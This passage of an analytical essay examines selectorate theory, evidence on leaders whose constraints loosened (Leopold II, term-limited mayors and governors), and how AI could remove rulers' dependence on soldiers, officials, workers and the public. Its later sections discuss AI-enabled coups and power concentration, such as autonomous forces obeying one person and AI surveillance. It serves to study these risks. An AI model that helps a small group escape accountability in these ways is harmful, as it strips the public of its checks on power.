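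Their 2026 study with Melnick compared each country with itself over time, so lasting national differences, such as a long tradition of honest administration, cannot explain why provision was better under larger coalitions. But the improvement might still be due to norms or laws that changed when the coalition did. For example, a country may acquire voters, independent courts and a free press within a few years of a dictatorship's fall.

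### Growth under small coalitions

Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson make a broader criticism, focused on autocracies, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015). They argue that many autocracies have no effective formal rules for replacing a leader, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition. They consider the measures of both groups flawed, which also casts doubt on the book's claims about how long rulers survive, and the model's assumptions too restrictive to capture how autocracies work.

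Gallagher and Hanson's main evidence comes from East Asia. The book's own scores for W, the size of the winning coalition, imply that the Philippines should have grown faster than Taiwan and South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly. China's growth took off after its 1978 reforms and Vietnam's after its 1986 reforms, while North Korea, which had the same scores, stayed poor. Gallagher and Hanson read selectorate theory as predicting that all communist states should look like North Korea.

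In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) explain the differences by who belonged to each coalition. The rulers of Taiwan and South Korea could not ignore private business and the technocrats who supported it. Export industries needed stable prices and educated workers, and policies that met these needs eventually benefited almost everyone. North Korea's coalition consisted of the ruler's family, party elites and military officers, and the officials in charge of any reform also ran the central plan. In China, reformist leaders hardly changed the number of people at the top, but they brought in provincial officials who gained from markets, and they promoted local officials largely according to economic growth and foreign investment.

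The original model cannot represent any of this, because it assumes that all members of the selectorate want the same things. Under that assumption, a junta of ten generals would have the same effect on policy as a committee of ten exporters. Gallagher and Hanson think who belongs to a coalition matters at least as much as its size.

Gallagher and Hanson also object that the model treats all public goods as a single quantity, so that schools and clinics rise and fall with political freedom. China has repeatedly provided social benefits without political freedom. Its state-owned firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001. When workers went on strike, the authorities often paid their overdue wages and pensions but imprisoned the organisers, and the government greatly expanded income support for city dwellers. Bueno de Mesquita himself described this strategy in a 2005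 article with George Downs, where they argued that successful autocrats supply roads and basic education while restricting the freedoms that help opponents organise. Gallagher and Hanson point out that the article does not mention the selectorate or the winning coalition.

Counting freedom as a public good also makes some tests of the theory circular. A country scores highly on W partly because rivals can compete for power, so we would expect high-scoring countries to have more political rights even if the theory were wrong. Results on schooling, health and clean water are better evidence.

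The East Asian cases contradict the prediction that governments with small coalitions will provide little. They fit better with the worked example, in which a leader who needed only one bloc was free to spend a great deal on the public or almost nothing. If real rulers have that much freedom, small-coalition governments should include both very good and very bad performers. Gallagher and Hanson cite a study by Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira that found this pattern, with both the best and the worst economic performances occurring in authoritarian states.

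The growth of South Korea and Taiwan also fits the broader claim about dependence better than it fits selectorate theory. Both governments faced hostile communist neighbours and possible unrest at home, and neither had oil or other natural wealth to fund itself. Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater call this condition "systemic vulnerability". A government in that position needs productive workers and a population that will not revolt, even if those people have no say in choosing the leader. This supports the first step of the AI argument and suggests that AI could matter a great deal in such a country by replacing the workers. But North Korea also faced a hostile neighbour and had a famine, so need alone did not determine how these governments behaved.

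If the coalition's membership made the difference, the argument's second step, that a record is weak evidence, also needs qualifying. Two governments may need the same number of supporters and still have different records, because the people around each leader want different things. Their records are then some evidence of those people's aims, and remain useful as long as the same people have influence.

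### Supporters with power of their own

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks disputes the theory's account of loyalty. She argues that the fear of losing one's place under a new leader explains loyalty in personal dictatorships but not in many other autocracies. Senior members of an established party, or officers in a professional army, often have careers and allies that do not depend on the present leader, so they can remove a reckless leader and expect to keep their positions. Weeks found that civilian autocracies with such elites were about as cautious as democracies in starting international conflicts.

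In the worked example, five of the ten blocs are essential, so a defecting bloc has an even chance of keeping its place. If party connections raised that chance to 90%, each bloc could demand about 10.7 instead of 5, and the leader's surplus would fall from 50 to about 21, even though W and S stayed the same. The extra payment goes to the elite in this example, but an elite that can demand more money can also demand better policies.

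Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, argues, much as Myerson does, that supporters may also be unsure of their places under the present leader, as they were under Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein, and that this uncertainty forces the leader to concede more. A leader's protection comes from the difference between a supporter's prospects under that leader and under a successor. The index in the 2003 book does not measure this difference, which may vary greatly between two autocracies with the same scores.

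This criticism affects the third step of the AI argument, that AI could remove a controller's dependence on other people. The number of people AI replaces would be a poor measure of how much constraint is lost. Replacing a thousand clerks might leave a leader no freer, while replacing a few generals who knew they could survive the leader's fall would remove people able to restrain the leader.

### Counting supporters more directly

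Recent research has tried to measure support without inferring it from elections and legislatures. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, use the population shares of ethnic groups. They define the selectorate as all groups that do not suffer political discrimination and the winning coalition as the groups with representation in power. This gives actual proportions of the population, but it treats every member of an ethnic group as a supporter.

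Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) present a much larger data set in *Behind the Throne*. They drew on about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size and social make-up of the groups that supported some 2,000 political regimes between 1789 and 2020. They count a group if it backs the regime and losing its support would make the regime substantially more likely to fall. On average, democracies have larger and more varied support coalitions than autocracies. But autocracies differ widely from one another, and their formal institutions explain only part of the difference. Knutsen and colleagues therefore conclude that estimating coalition size from institutions, as earlier researchers did, introduces considerable measurement error.

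Measurement error can hide a real relationship, so the theory may be better than the old tests suggest. Knutsen and his colleagues also found that autocracies broadened their support during the twentieth century. Some East Asian rulers may have needed more people than their scores for W implied, which would make their countries' growth less of an anomaly. But the new data include any group that could endanger the regime by withdrawing its support, whether or not it has a formal say in choosing the leader. A theory built on such groups is closer to the general claim about dependence than to selectorate theory. The reasoning may also be circular, because experts who know that a regime treated workers well may be more likely to list workers among its supporters.

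One companion study reportedly found that regimes supported by the urban working class expanded welfare programmes more than other regimes did, even for people outside that class. This is evidence for the first step of the AI argument, since rulers provided more when they relied on workers. It is also evidence for Gallagher and Hanson's point that a coalition's membership matters.

*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises another companion study, on how long regimes last. Regimes with larger or more diverse coalitions lasted longer, even among autocracies. Holding the number of supporters constant, an otherwise average regime supported by a single social group had a predicted chance of about 10% of breaking down in the following year, compared with below 4% for one supported by ten or more groups.

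This could be true even if leaders with small coalitions survive longest, as the theory claims, because a regime can outlast many leaders, as the American presidency has. The results on coups are harder to reconcile with the theory. Larger coalitions reduced the risk that a popular uprising would end the regime, but they did not seem to reduce the risk from military coups or from self-coups, in which sitting leaders overturn the rules that brought them to power. Selectorate theory implies that countries with coalitions above the cut point should be safe from coups. An average effect across coalitions of every size could miss such a threshold, so the finding neither supports nor refutes the idea.

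### Which causes which

Even a perfect measure of W would not explain why some leaders have larger coalitions than others. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue that leaders change the size of the coalition themselves. A leader who expects a mass uprising widens it to win back the public, and one who expects a coup narrows it by purging disloyal insiders. They estimated the risk of each threat from factors such as the leader's health, the state of the economy and the existing institutions. These estimates predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did, which makes sense if leaders usually act on a threat before it arrives.

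Fear of revolt also complicates every comparison between countries. If it leads a ruler both to widen the coalition and to build schools, countries with larger coalitions will have more schools even if coalition size has no effect of its own. The first step of the AI argument would still hold, because a ruler who fears revolt depends on the people, but it would rest on their ability to rebel rather than on the number of essential supporters.

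A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how many supporters a leader needs. In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015), Bausch had leaders compete in a game between groups, divide the winnings within their own group and then stand for re-selection. Leaders who needed a large coalition distributed their winnings mainly as public goods. Those who needed a small one were more likely to give private goods to particular people, and in later rounds they gave more to people who had supported them, which large-coalition leaders did not do.

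National wealth, courts and political traditions can hardly explain a difference between groups in the same laboratory, so the experiment is cleaner evidence that dependence on supporters affects conduct than the cross-country regressions are. But dividing winnings in a game is very different from governing a country, where losing power may mean prison or death. Leaders who needed few supporters also kept more for themselves as the rounds went on. Bausch suggests that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power. A prediction based on their first few rounds would have overestimated their later generosity.

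## What past conduct reveals when a leader's supporters change

Leaders with different aims can leave nearly the same record while they depend on the same supporters. An observer can still learn something about a leader's aims from that record. How much the observer can learn depends on how often each kind of leader would have behaved well.

### Ten good years under constraint

Suppose that a new leader needs many supporters and is equally likely to be public-spirited or self-interested. With that many supporters to satisfy, a public-spirited leader governs well in 95% of years and a self-interested one in 90%. (These rates are invented.) Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, each good year multiplies the odds that the leader is public-spirited by 0.95/0.90. Ten good years raise those odds from 1 to about 1.7, which is a 63% chance.

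Now suppose the leader needs no supporters. A public-spirited leader still governs well in 95% of years, but a self-interested one does so in only 20%. One good year multiplies the odds that the leader is public-spirited by 4.75, which raises the probability to 83%. If the leader were constrained, an observer would need about 29 good years to become as confident.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the leader is public-spirited |
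|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One good year under constraint | 51% |
| Ten good years under constraint | 63% |
| One bad year under constraint | 33% |
| One good year without constraint | 83% |
| One bad year without constraint | 6% |

A bad year under constraint is more informative than a good one, because a self-interested leader is twice as likely as other leaders to have a bad year. It takes about 13 good years to offset the evidence from one bad year.

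The same record predicts conduct much better while conditions don't change. After ten good years, the leader has a 93% chance of governing well in the next year if the constraint remains. If the constraint disappears, the chance drops to 67%, compared with 57.5% for a leader with no record.

Even this may overstate what we can learn from ten years of conduct, because the calculation treats each year as a separate test. If a self-interested leader who benefits from governing well in one year also benefits from it in the next nine, ten good years provide little more evidence than one.

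*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) gives a general version of the formula for voters judging a politician. In its model, honest politicians always do what voters want. Corrupt ones imitate them when the money they could steal now is worth less than another term in office. If a share π of politicians are honest and a corrupt one imitates them with probability λ, a politician who has behaved well is honest with probability π/(π + (1−π)λ). If all corrupt politicians imitate the honest ones, λ is 1 and the probability is still π, so voters have learned nothing. A more valuable office gives corrupt politicians more reason to imitate honest ones, so strong incentives can produce excellent conduct that doesn't help voters tell who is honest.

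### Good forecasts and changed rules

Economists ran into a similar problem with statistical models of the economy. Some models fitted to past data implied that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that such models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this was not evidence of what would happen under a new policy. The equations described choices people made to suit their circumstances, and a new policy would change those circumstances, leading people to choose differently. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

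In one of his examples, households base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, so they spend more of a pay rise they expect to last than of a windfall. An economist who measures how much of each extra dollar they spend is therefore partly measuring how often past changes in income lasted. If incomes become more erratic, the old figure will be wrong even though the households' preferences haven't changed.

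A leader's habit of building schools may be a rule of this kind. It could have lasted fifty years because schools won votes or produced taxpayers, and observers could not tell from that record whether it would continue once the leader needed neither. Lucas also expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. If leaders do too, a controller's first years with transformative AI could look much like its earlier record, and observers might relax too soon.

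The critique applies only to conduct that circumstances produced. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), James Fearon distinguishes between selecting good types of politician and sanctioning poor performance. A politician whom voters selected for honesty should stay honest after the last election, but one who behaved well only for fear of defeat no longer has that reason to do so. The second step of the AI argument, that a record formed under dependence is weak evidence, is therefore strongest where good conduct came from the threat of sanctions.

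Sanctions also interfere with selection, since voters cannot identify opportunists who are behaving well to avoid punishment. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) presents a model in which good politicians always make an effort and opportunists may shirk. When the opportunists cannot be fully disciplined, selection dominates. But selection protects the public only if those choosing the leader look for public spirit. A party congress or a company board might select for loyalty or results instead, and those qualities would also persist after the leader stopped depending on its support.

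### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

The most direct evidence would come from a leader who stayed the same while the supporters changed. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State, in central Africa, from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment. In Belgium, Leopold had to work with a government that depended on votes, while in the Congo he needed only the armed men he hired.

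According to Bueno de Mesquita, Leopold was an excellent king of Belgium. He supported a large road and railway building programme and an 1889 law that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day. In the same years, his police in the Congo, the Force Publique, used forced labour to collect rubber. The police earned low salaries and large commissions, and met their quotas by torture and murder. They cut off hands to prove they had killed rebels, but the dead were often villagers who had resisted forced labour. In the Congo, Leopold built roads only where they helped to move rubber, and he sent the colony almost nothing but weapons.

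An observer in 1885 could have judged Leopold by his twenty years as king of Belgium. With the invented rates above, twenty good years would have meant a 75% chance that he was public-spirited.

Racism is an obvious rival explanation, so Bueno de Mesquita also considers Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese who took power in the same territory in 1965 and ruled for 32 years. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, and he stole so much that, according to Bueno de Mesquita, people coined the word "kleptocracy" for his government. Bueno de Mesquita attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to him and shows that Zaire, as Mobutu's Congo was called, had lower incomes and more torture than the African average. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that racism isn't needed to explain misrule on this scale.

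Mobutu's rule is not an independent test, however, because he inherited the country that Leopold had damaged. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, compared places on either side of the arbitrarily drawn borders of Leopold's rubber concessions. People inside the former concessions are still poorer, less healthy and less educated than those outside, and their village chiefs provide fewer public goods. Lowes and Montero also note that all the colonial powers granted concessions to private companies, and that in Africa these typically involved violence. Some of those powers had parliaments and voters at home. Against this kind of objection, Bueno de Mesquita argues that atrocities elsewhere were less extreme because governments at home imposed at least a modest restraint. Mobutu's rule shows that a ruler can misgovern the Congo without racism, but racism may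 still have played a part in what Leopold did.

The Belgian half of the comparison is weaker still. Leopold was a hereditary king, so voters could not remove him, and the reforms were acts of parliament that he supported or signed. Ministers who needed votes may be largely responsible for the good record. It is also hard to attribute the reforms to a large coalition, since by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures only 137,000 people, about 2% of the population, could vote early in the reign. The children whom the 1889 law protected could not vote, and neither could most of their parents. Parliament passed that law three years after riots in the industrial districts, so fear of revolt may explain it better than the number of essential supporters does.

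It is also unclear whether Leopold improved the Belgian economy. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that growth was already impressive before 1865, but argues that Leopold strengthened it, citing a regression on fuel consumption. However, the coefficients he reports imply that consumption grew about half as fast during the reign as in the other years between 1830 and 1991.

Popular versions of the story are less accurate. The Globalist's *Dateline Congo* (2010), adapted from one of Bueno de Mesquita's books, lists compulsory primary schooling among the achievements of Leopold's reign, as the 2007 article does, but Belgium introduced it in 1914, after his death. Both also credit him with universal male suffrage, which Parliament granted in 1893 during a general strike, with extra votes for richer and better-educated men. The Globalist's version says the Force Publique murdered perhaps ten million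 people. Estimates of that size are of the total fall in population, which resulted from disease, hunger and fewer births as well as killing, and there was no earlier census to measure it against.

Belgium and the Congo differed in more than coalition size. In Belgium, public goods benefited the voters whom ministers had to please, as well as everyone else. In the Congo, roads and clinics would have served none of the people Leopold needed to please, so he had no reason to provide them. Rising world demand for rubber also made cruelty far more profitable there.

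Leopold depended heavily on the Congolese for their labour, because gathering rubber took enormous amounts of it, and he got it by force. This is a problem for the broad claim that leaders provide for the people they need. A ruler who needs people's work has a reason to treat them well only if they can withhold it, or if they work better when healthy, educated or free.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that the ruler of the Congo comes closer to the real Leopold than the king of Belgium does, because Leopold inherited the Belgian system but was free to choose how to govern the Congo. Yet he also writes that the theory would predict the same conduct from any unconstrained leader. If so, Leopold's conduct there reveals nothing particular about him. The argument also assumes that Leopold would have treated Belgians as he treated the Congolese if he had been equally free in Belgium, but he may have cared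 more about Belgians.

The case is therefore poor evidence that coalition size explains the difference, but it supports the narrower claim about track records, because it shows that one person can have a respectable record in one setting and commit atrocities in another. Bueno de Mesquita writes that it is hard to tell whether leaders with large coalitions are really civic-minded, and that it probably does not matter. However, whether they are civic-minded would matter if they stopped needing the coalition.

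### Politicians in their last term

Term limits provide less dramatic evidence, but from many more cases. A politician who cannot run again no longer needs voters' support, though courts, auditors and colleagues can still constrain them.

Ferraz and Finan studied Brazil, where mayors can serve two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan searched the audit reports on 476 municipalities for rigged contracts, diverted funds and inflated invoices. Corruption involved 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, who could not run again. When they adjusted for differences between the mayors and between the municipalities, the gap widened from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

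The two groups were different people, so something other than the term limit might explain the gap. To check, Ferraz and Finan looked at towns where the incumbent had narrowly won or lost the previous election, so that it was nearly a matter of chance whether the mayor was in a first or second term. In those towns the gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the statistical model, though the estimates were less precise. The gap also persisted when they compared second-term mayors only with either first-term mayors who later won re-election or first-term mayors who had held office before. But they did not follow the same mayor from one term to the next.

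The gap depended on what else restrained the mayor. In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors had similar levels of corruption. In towns without local media, the possibility of re-election reduced corruption by nine points. Losing one kind of dependence may therefore do little harm while other restraints hold, but a controller with transformative AI might lose several at once.

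These results also count against the most pessimistic reading of the AI argument. Even under mayors who had nothing more to gain from voters, auditors found no corruption in more than 92% of the money. The estimate has also shrunk since an earlier version of the study, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007), which reported that mayors in their final term misappropriated a 57% larger share. The raw figures in the published article imply a share about 35% larger.

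Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, found that between 1950 and 1986, taxes and spending in American states changed when a Democratic governor could not run again. When they later extended the data to the mid-1990s, the effect of term limits had faded.

Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not Bruce) and Rose (2011) offer an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. Many states moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit during the study period, which allowed the researchers to compare first-term governors who could run again with those who could not. Neither group had yet won re-election as governor, so a difference between them should come from the incentive to please voters. Where governors could run again, spending was about 5% lower, taxes were about 4% lower and annual economic growth was about 0.7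 percentage points higher.

They then compared re-elected governors in their final term with governors limited to a single term. Neither group could run again, but spending was about 4% lower and taxes about 3% lower under the re-elected governors. Growth was also higher, though that difference was not statistically significant in the main test. Having been re-elected had about as large an effect as being able to run again. As states relaxed their limits, more governors in their last term had already been re-elected, which could have hidden the effect of losing the incentive to please voters.

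This is evidence against the AI argument. Part of what made the re-elected governors better persisted after they stopped depending on voters, so their records had some predictive value. But Alt and his colleagues interpret that part as competence, including experience gained in office, which would make a well-meaning controller more useful but an ill-meaning one more dangerous. Low taxes and spending are also a debatable measure of good government.

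Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019), in *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, used governors' approval ratings to estimate what share of governors were good and what share were bad. They assumed that good governors always work hard and that bad ones do so only when they have an outside reason. This approach is one answer to the Lucas critique, because it looks for characteristics that should stay fixed when the rules change. They estimated that 52% of governors were good, and that the chance of re-election made 27% of the bad ones work hard in their first term. Because these bad governors imitated good ones, elections were about 30% less effective at selecting good governors.

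On these estimates, a governor's first term reveals more than the ten good years in the invented example. An observer who could see that a governor was working hard would put the chance of a good type at about 80%, because most bad governors do not work hard. Aruoba and his colleagues estimate that if voters could see effort too, more bad governors would work hard, 42% in all. The observer would then put the chance at only about 72%, because hard work would be weaker evidence of a good type.

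They also found that approval did not differ significantly between first and second terms across all governors. Looking only at governors who won re-election comes closer to following the same people. Their approval was more than five percentage points higher in the first term in the monthly and yearly data. When the ratings were averaged over whole terms, the gap was about two points and not significant. Some decline is likely anyway, because winning re-election often takes a lucky first term.

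Studies of retiring members of the US Congress follow the same people over time. In the research that Alt and colleagues review, members voted less often in their last term. Some researchers found that members also voted more according to their own views, while others found no significant change in how they voted.

### What remains informative in a record

An act is good evidence of a leader's aims if a leader with different aims would rarely have done it. The clearest examples are acts that lose the leader support, such as protecting an unpopular minority or obeying a court ruling that angers essential supporters. Keeping a pledge after it has become a burden is likewise better evidence than making it, whether the pledge is a company's or a president's.

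The leader must really have given something up, though, and an outsider may misjudge whether he did. In the 2022 talk at Harvard's Growth Lab, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita said that supporters who are paid more than their loyalty requires should wonder why, because the leader may be unsure how much is enough or may be preparing a purge. He gave Vladimir Putin's government as an example of one that was overpaying. A leader who seems generous to the people around him may only be nervous, so generosity towards people who could neither help nor harm him is better evidence.

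How a leader spends the discretionary surplus also shows what the leader values, because supporters do not dictate that spending. Bueno de Mesquita's article on Leopold names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who used their discretion to benefit the public, and Mobutu as one who looted the state. It describes Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro as leaders who wanted to help the poor but whose policies made the poor suffer. Discretionary spending can therefore reveal bad judgement as well as bad intentions, and a controller with transformative AI would need to be free of both.

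Spending may therefore reveal more about an autocrat's aims than about a democratic leader's. An autocrat who spends a large surplus on rural clinics gives better evidence of goodwill than a president who builds the same clinics to win an election. Spending that surplus on palaces is likewise good evidence that the autocrat lacks goodwill.

A leader's conduct is more informative after a constraint has loosened than before. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that term limits can help voters because they make office less valuable. Politicians then have less reason to hide their preferences, and voters can more easily identify and remove those whose preferences differ from their own. Bueno de Mesquita suggests a similar test for autocrats, who have reason to imitate democrats in their first year or so but can show their "true colors" once they have consolidated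 power.

Even a constrained leader may push against the limits. Leopold openly regretted the constitutional restrictions on him, twice forced out governments whose policies he disliked, and tried several times to acquire a colony before he got the Congo. These facts were a better guide than the Belgian reforms to what he might do with absolute power.

A leader's conduct after a constraint loosens reveals less if the leader expects a much larger prize later. In Ferraz and Finan's model, a corrupt politician behaves well whenever the future benefits of office exceed the present temptation. A controller that expected to gain transformative AI within a few years, and needed other people's trust to get it, would have an unusually strong reason to behave well until then, even when constraints loosened.

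## Which supporters AI could replace

A controller that behaves well while it waits for transformative AI may change once it has the technology, but only to the extent that AI reduces its need for people. Leaders need people in several ways, and AI might end one kind of dependence long before another.

Many of the people a government needs, such as conscripts and taxpayers, may be outside its winning coalition. W, the number of essential supporters, can therefore fall while the government still depends on these other people, or stay the same while that dependence falls. If AI replaced a few senior officers in a dictatorship, the coalition could shrink sharply while everyone else kept working and paying taxes. AI could also take over every job in a democracy without removing any voters from the winning coalition, as long as votes still decided who governed.

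| Whom the leader needs | What they can withhold | What AI would have to do | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Force, by refusing orders or standing aside | Use force without human operators | W, if commanders lose the power to remove the leader |
| Workers and taxpayers | Labour and revenue | Produce the income that the state taxes | The tax revenue that public goods bring back |
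| Officials | Administration, by delay, refusal or leaks | Carry out orders and run services | The cost of providing goods, and W if senior officials are essential |
| The wider public | Acquiescence, by protest or revolt | Detect or discourage opposition | The least that outsiders will accept without rebelling |

### Soldiers and police

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his colleagues describe two ways security forces restrain a government. If it does too much harm to its own forces, or to the part of the population they come from, the forces might overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this reluctance to obey a crucial check on power. They argue that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers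 are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI that only helps soldiers leaves this check in place, since a drone pilot can still refuse to fire. The check disappears only if machines use force without human operators and obey one person or a small group. Militaries have reasons to be cautious about deploying such machines, but Forethought expects competition between countries to push them to do so. The machines would not have to replace a whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the military did not intervene.

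The effect on W depends on who commands the machines. Generals are essential supporters because thousands of people obey them. If the same generals commanded the machines, the president would need those generals as much as before. But if the president commanded the machines directly, the generals would lose their power over the president and W would fall, which would let the president spend less on the public.

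Supporters may respond before AI makes them unnecessary. In the worked example, they expect rewards for as long as the leader survives. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-four chance each year that AI will make the essential blocs unnecessary, whoever is in power. Promises of future payment are then worth less, so the leader has to pay more now. With five essential blocs out of ten, the private payment rises from 5 to about 8.6 per bloc, and the surplus falls from 50 to about 32.

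A leader might be most constrained shortly before automation. Forethought points out that someone who took power with human help could later replace even their closest allies with AI. Allies who understood this would have good reason to refuse to help while the leader still needed them. But if supporters expected a challenger to replace them sooner than the present leader would, they would gain less by defecting and would accept smaller rewards for staying loyal.

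### Workers and taxpayers

Workers produce the income that governments tax, and they can withhold it by striking, working less, hiding their earnings or leaving the country. Kulveit and his colleagues note that pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, so a government that lost its workers' cooperation would lose most of its tax base. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody can seize a person's labour, though they can lock the person up. Leopold did force people to collect rubber, which is a partial counterexample, but force works much less well on engineers and doctors because their effort is harder to check.

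AI that did this work would change what leaders provide even if W stayed the same. Leaders who depend on taxes have a reason to pay for schools and roads, and they would lose that reason if AI supplied the revenue without the public's help.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, calls this change the end of mutual dependence between classes. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward to run his estate. Industrial elites had a strong interest in public schools and health care because they needed skilled and healthy workers. Carvalho raises the extreme possibility, without predicting it, that elites with AI and capable robots would have no material interest in the population's welfare.

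A government can escape its dependence on taxpayers, however, only if it can tax whatever replaces them. Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, its payroll and much of what it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would sell nothing and the government would have nothing to tax. He therefore expects governments to make deals with AI companies over taxation, which would give the companies considerable power over what the state pays for.

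On this account, the government would depend for money on a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers. If those companies could bring the leader down by withholding money, they would become essential supporters. A leader could reward them with private goods, such as exemptions from competition law, which would cost much less than running schools for everyone. Paying the public an income out of AI profits would help people who had lost their jobs, but Kulveit and his colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on them.

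### Officials

In the original model, the winner simply spends as announced. Real leaders need officials to collect the money, run the clinics and enforce the rules, and those officials can delay, apply a harsh rule leniently, leak a document or resign. Private organisations have the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone leading that many people must persuade them that the work is at least acceptable.

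*Gradual Disempowerment* observes that an AI system fully controlled by its operators would not take bribes, build its own following or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens could benefit from better services and less petty corruption. They could also lose, because outsiders often hear about an abuse only when an official leaks a document.

AI would also make public goods cheaper. Under the rule from the Chicago lecture slides, a leader provides a good worth 1 to each citizen only if it costs less than W, the number of essential supporters. A leader with five essential supporters would reject a health programme that cost 8. If AI cut the cost to 4, the leader would approve it. If AI then reduced the number of essential supporters to three, the leader would cancel it.

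Services could therefore improve in the early years of automation even under a leader who cared nothing for the public. Observers might mistake the improvement for goodwill while the leader's need for people was falling.

### The public as a source of revolt

People outside the winning coalition can still threaten a leader by rebelling. Carvalho follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest. In the model, the leader must give outsiders a minimum amount to keep them from rebelling. AI could lower that minimum by making revolt harder to organise.

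The evidence is strongest for surveillance. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and that the technology helped to suppress it. AI also reduces the number of people a government needs to carry out surveillance. A general ban on meeting and communicating would cut the revenue of a government that relies on taxes. Surveillance that identifies organisers would let such a government suppress opposition without a general ban.

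*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six police, surveillance and military systems in six countries, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. The researchers had expected these features to vary greatly between types of regime. In some cases, users did not comply with formal requirements for human oversight. The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it covers only six systems, chosen partly because public information about them was available. It does suggest that a government with a good record may already own tools that would make it less afraid of its citizens.

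Persuasion is a more speculative substitute for consent. Carvalho imagines people withdrawing into AI-generated worlds that suit them better than politics does. Hadshar worries more that people won't understand what is happening, either because technology changes so fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse them. If people don't notice that they are losing influence, they won't rebel to keep it.

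### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future United States in which a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, without anyone needing to seize power by force. The country still holds elections, but party insiders choose the candidates using AI systems from large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer.

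The winning coalition in this story is formally as large as it is today, but no candidate can reach the voters without the companies' approval, so the companies are essential too. Selectorate theory relies on a challenger who is free to offer supporters more than the leader does. If every challenger must first satisfy the same companies, voters can still choose between two levels of payment, but not elect someone who would limit the companies' power.

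Kulveit and his colleagues go further and argue that people could lose influence even if nobody intended it. Companies and governments would hand work to AI because their competitors were doing so, and institutions would gradually stop responding to people. In the end, no particular person might be in control. A leader's past conduct would then matter little, because even a well-meaning leader could no longer control what happened.

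The three accounts therefore differ on what citizens should worry about. Forethought's coup plotter needs AI systems that obey one person. Hadshar's oligarchs need a comfortable, poorly informed public. The drift that Kulveit and his colleagues describe requires only competition, and rules against illegal orders would do little to stop it. In the other direction, 80,000 Hours notes that strong commercial competition could give ordinary people access to excellent AI, and that most of today's powerful people would lose if a few rivals gained control.

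### How much work still depends on people in 2026

Businesses today depend heavily on their staff. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a supplement to the survey behind those figures, finds that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Only about 10% of the businesses surveyed responded to the supplement, according to a presentation at the National Academies, but that still amounted to about 117,000 responses.

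Other surveys find much wider use, depending on who is asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of people in a survey of individuals said they used generative AI for work. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (@IT, 2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but more than 90% said it had not affected employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

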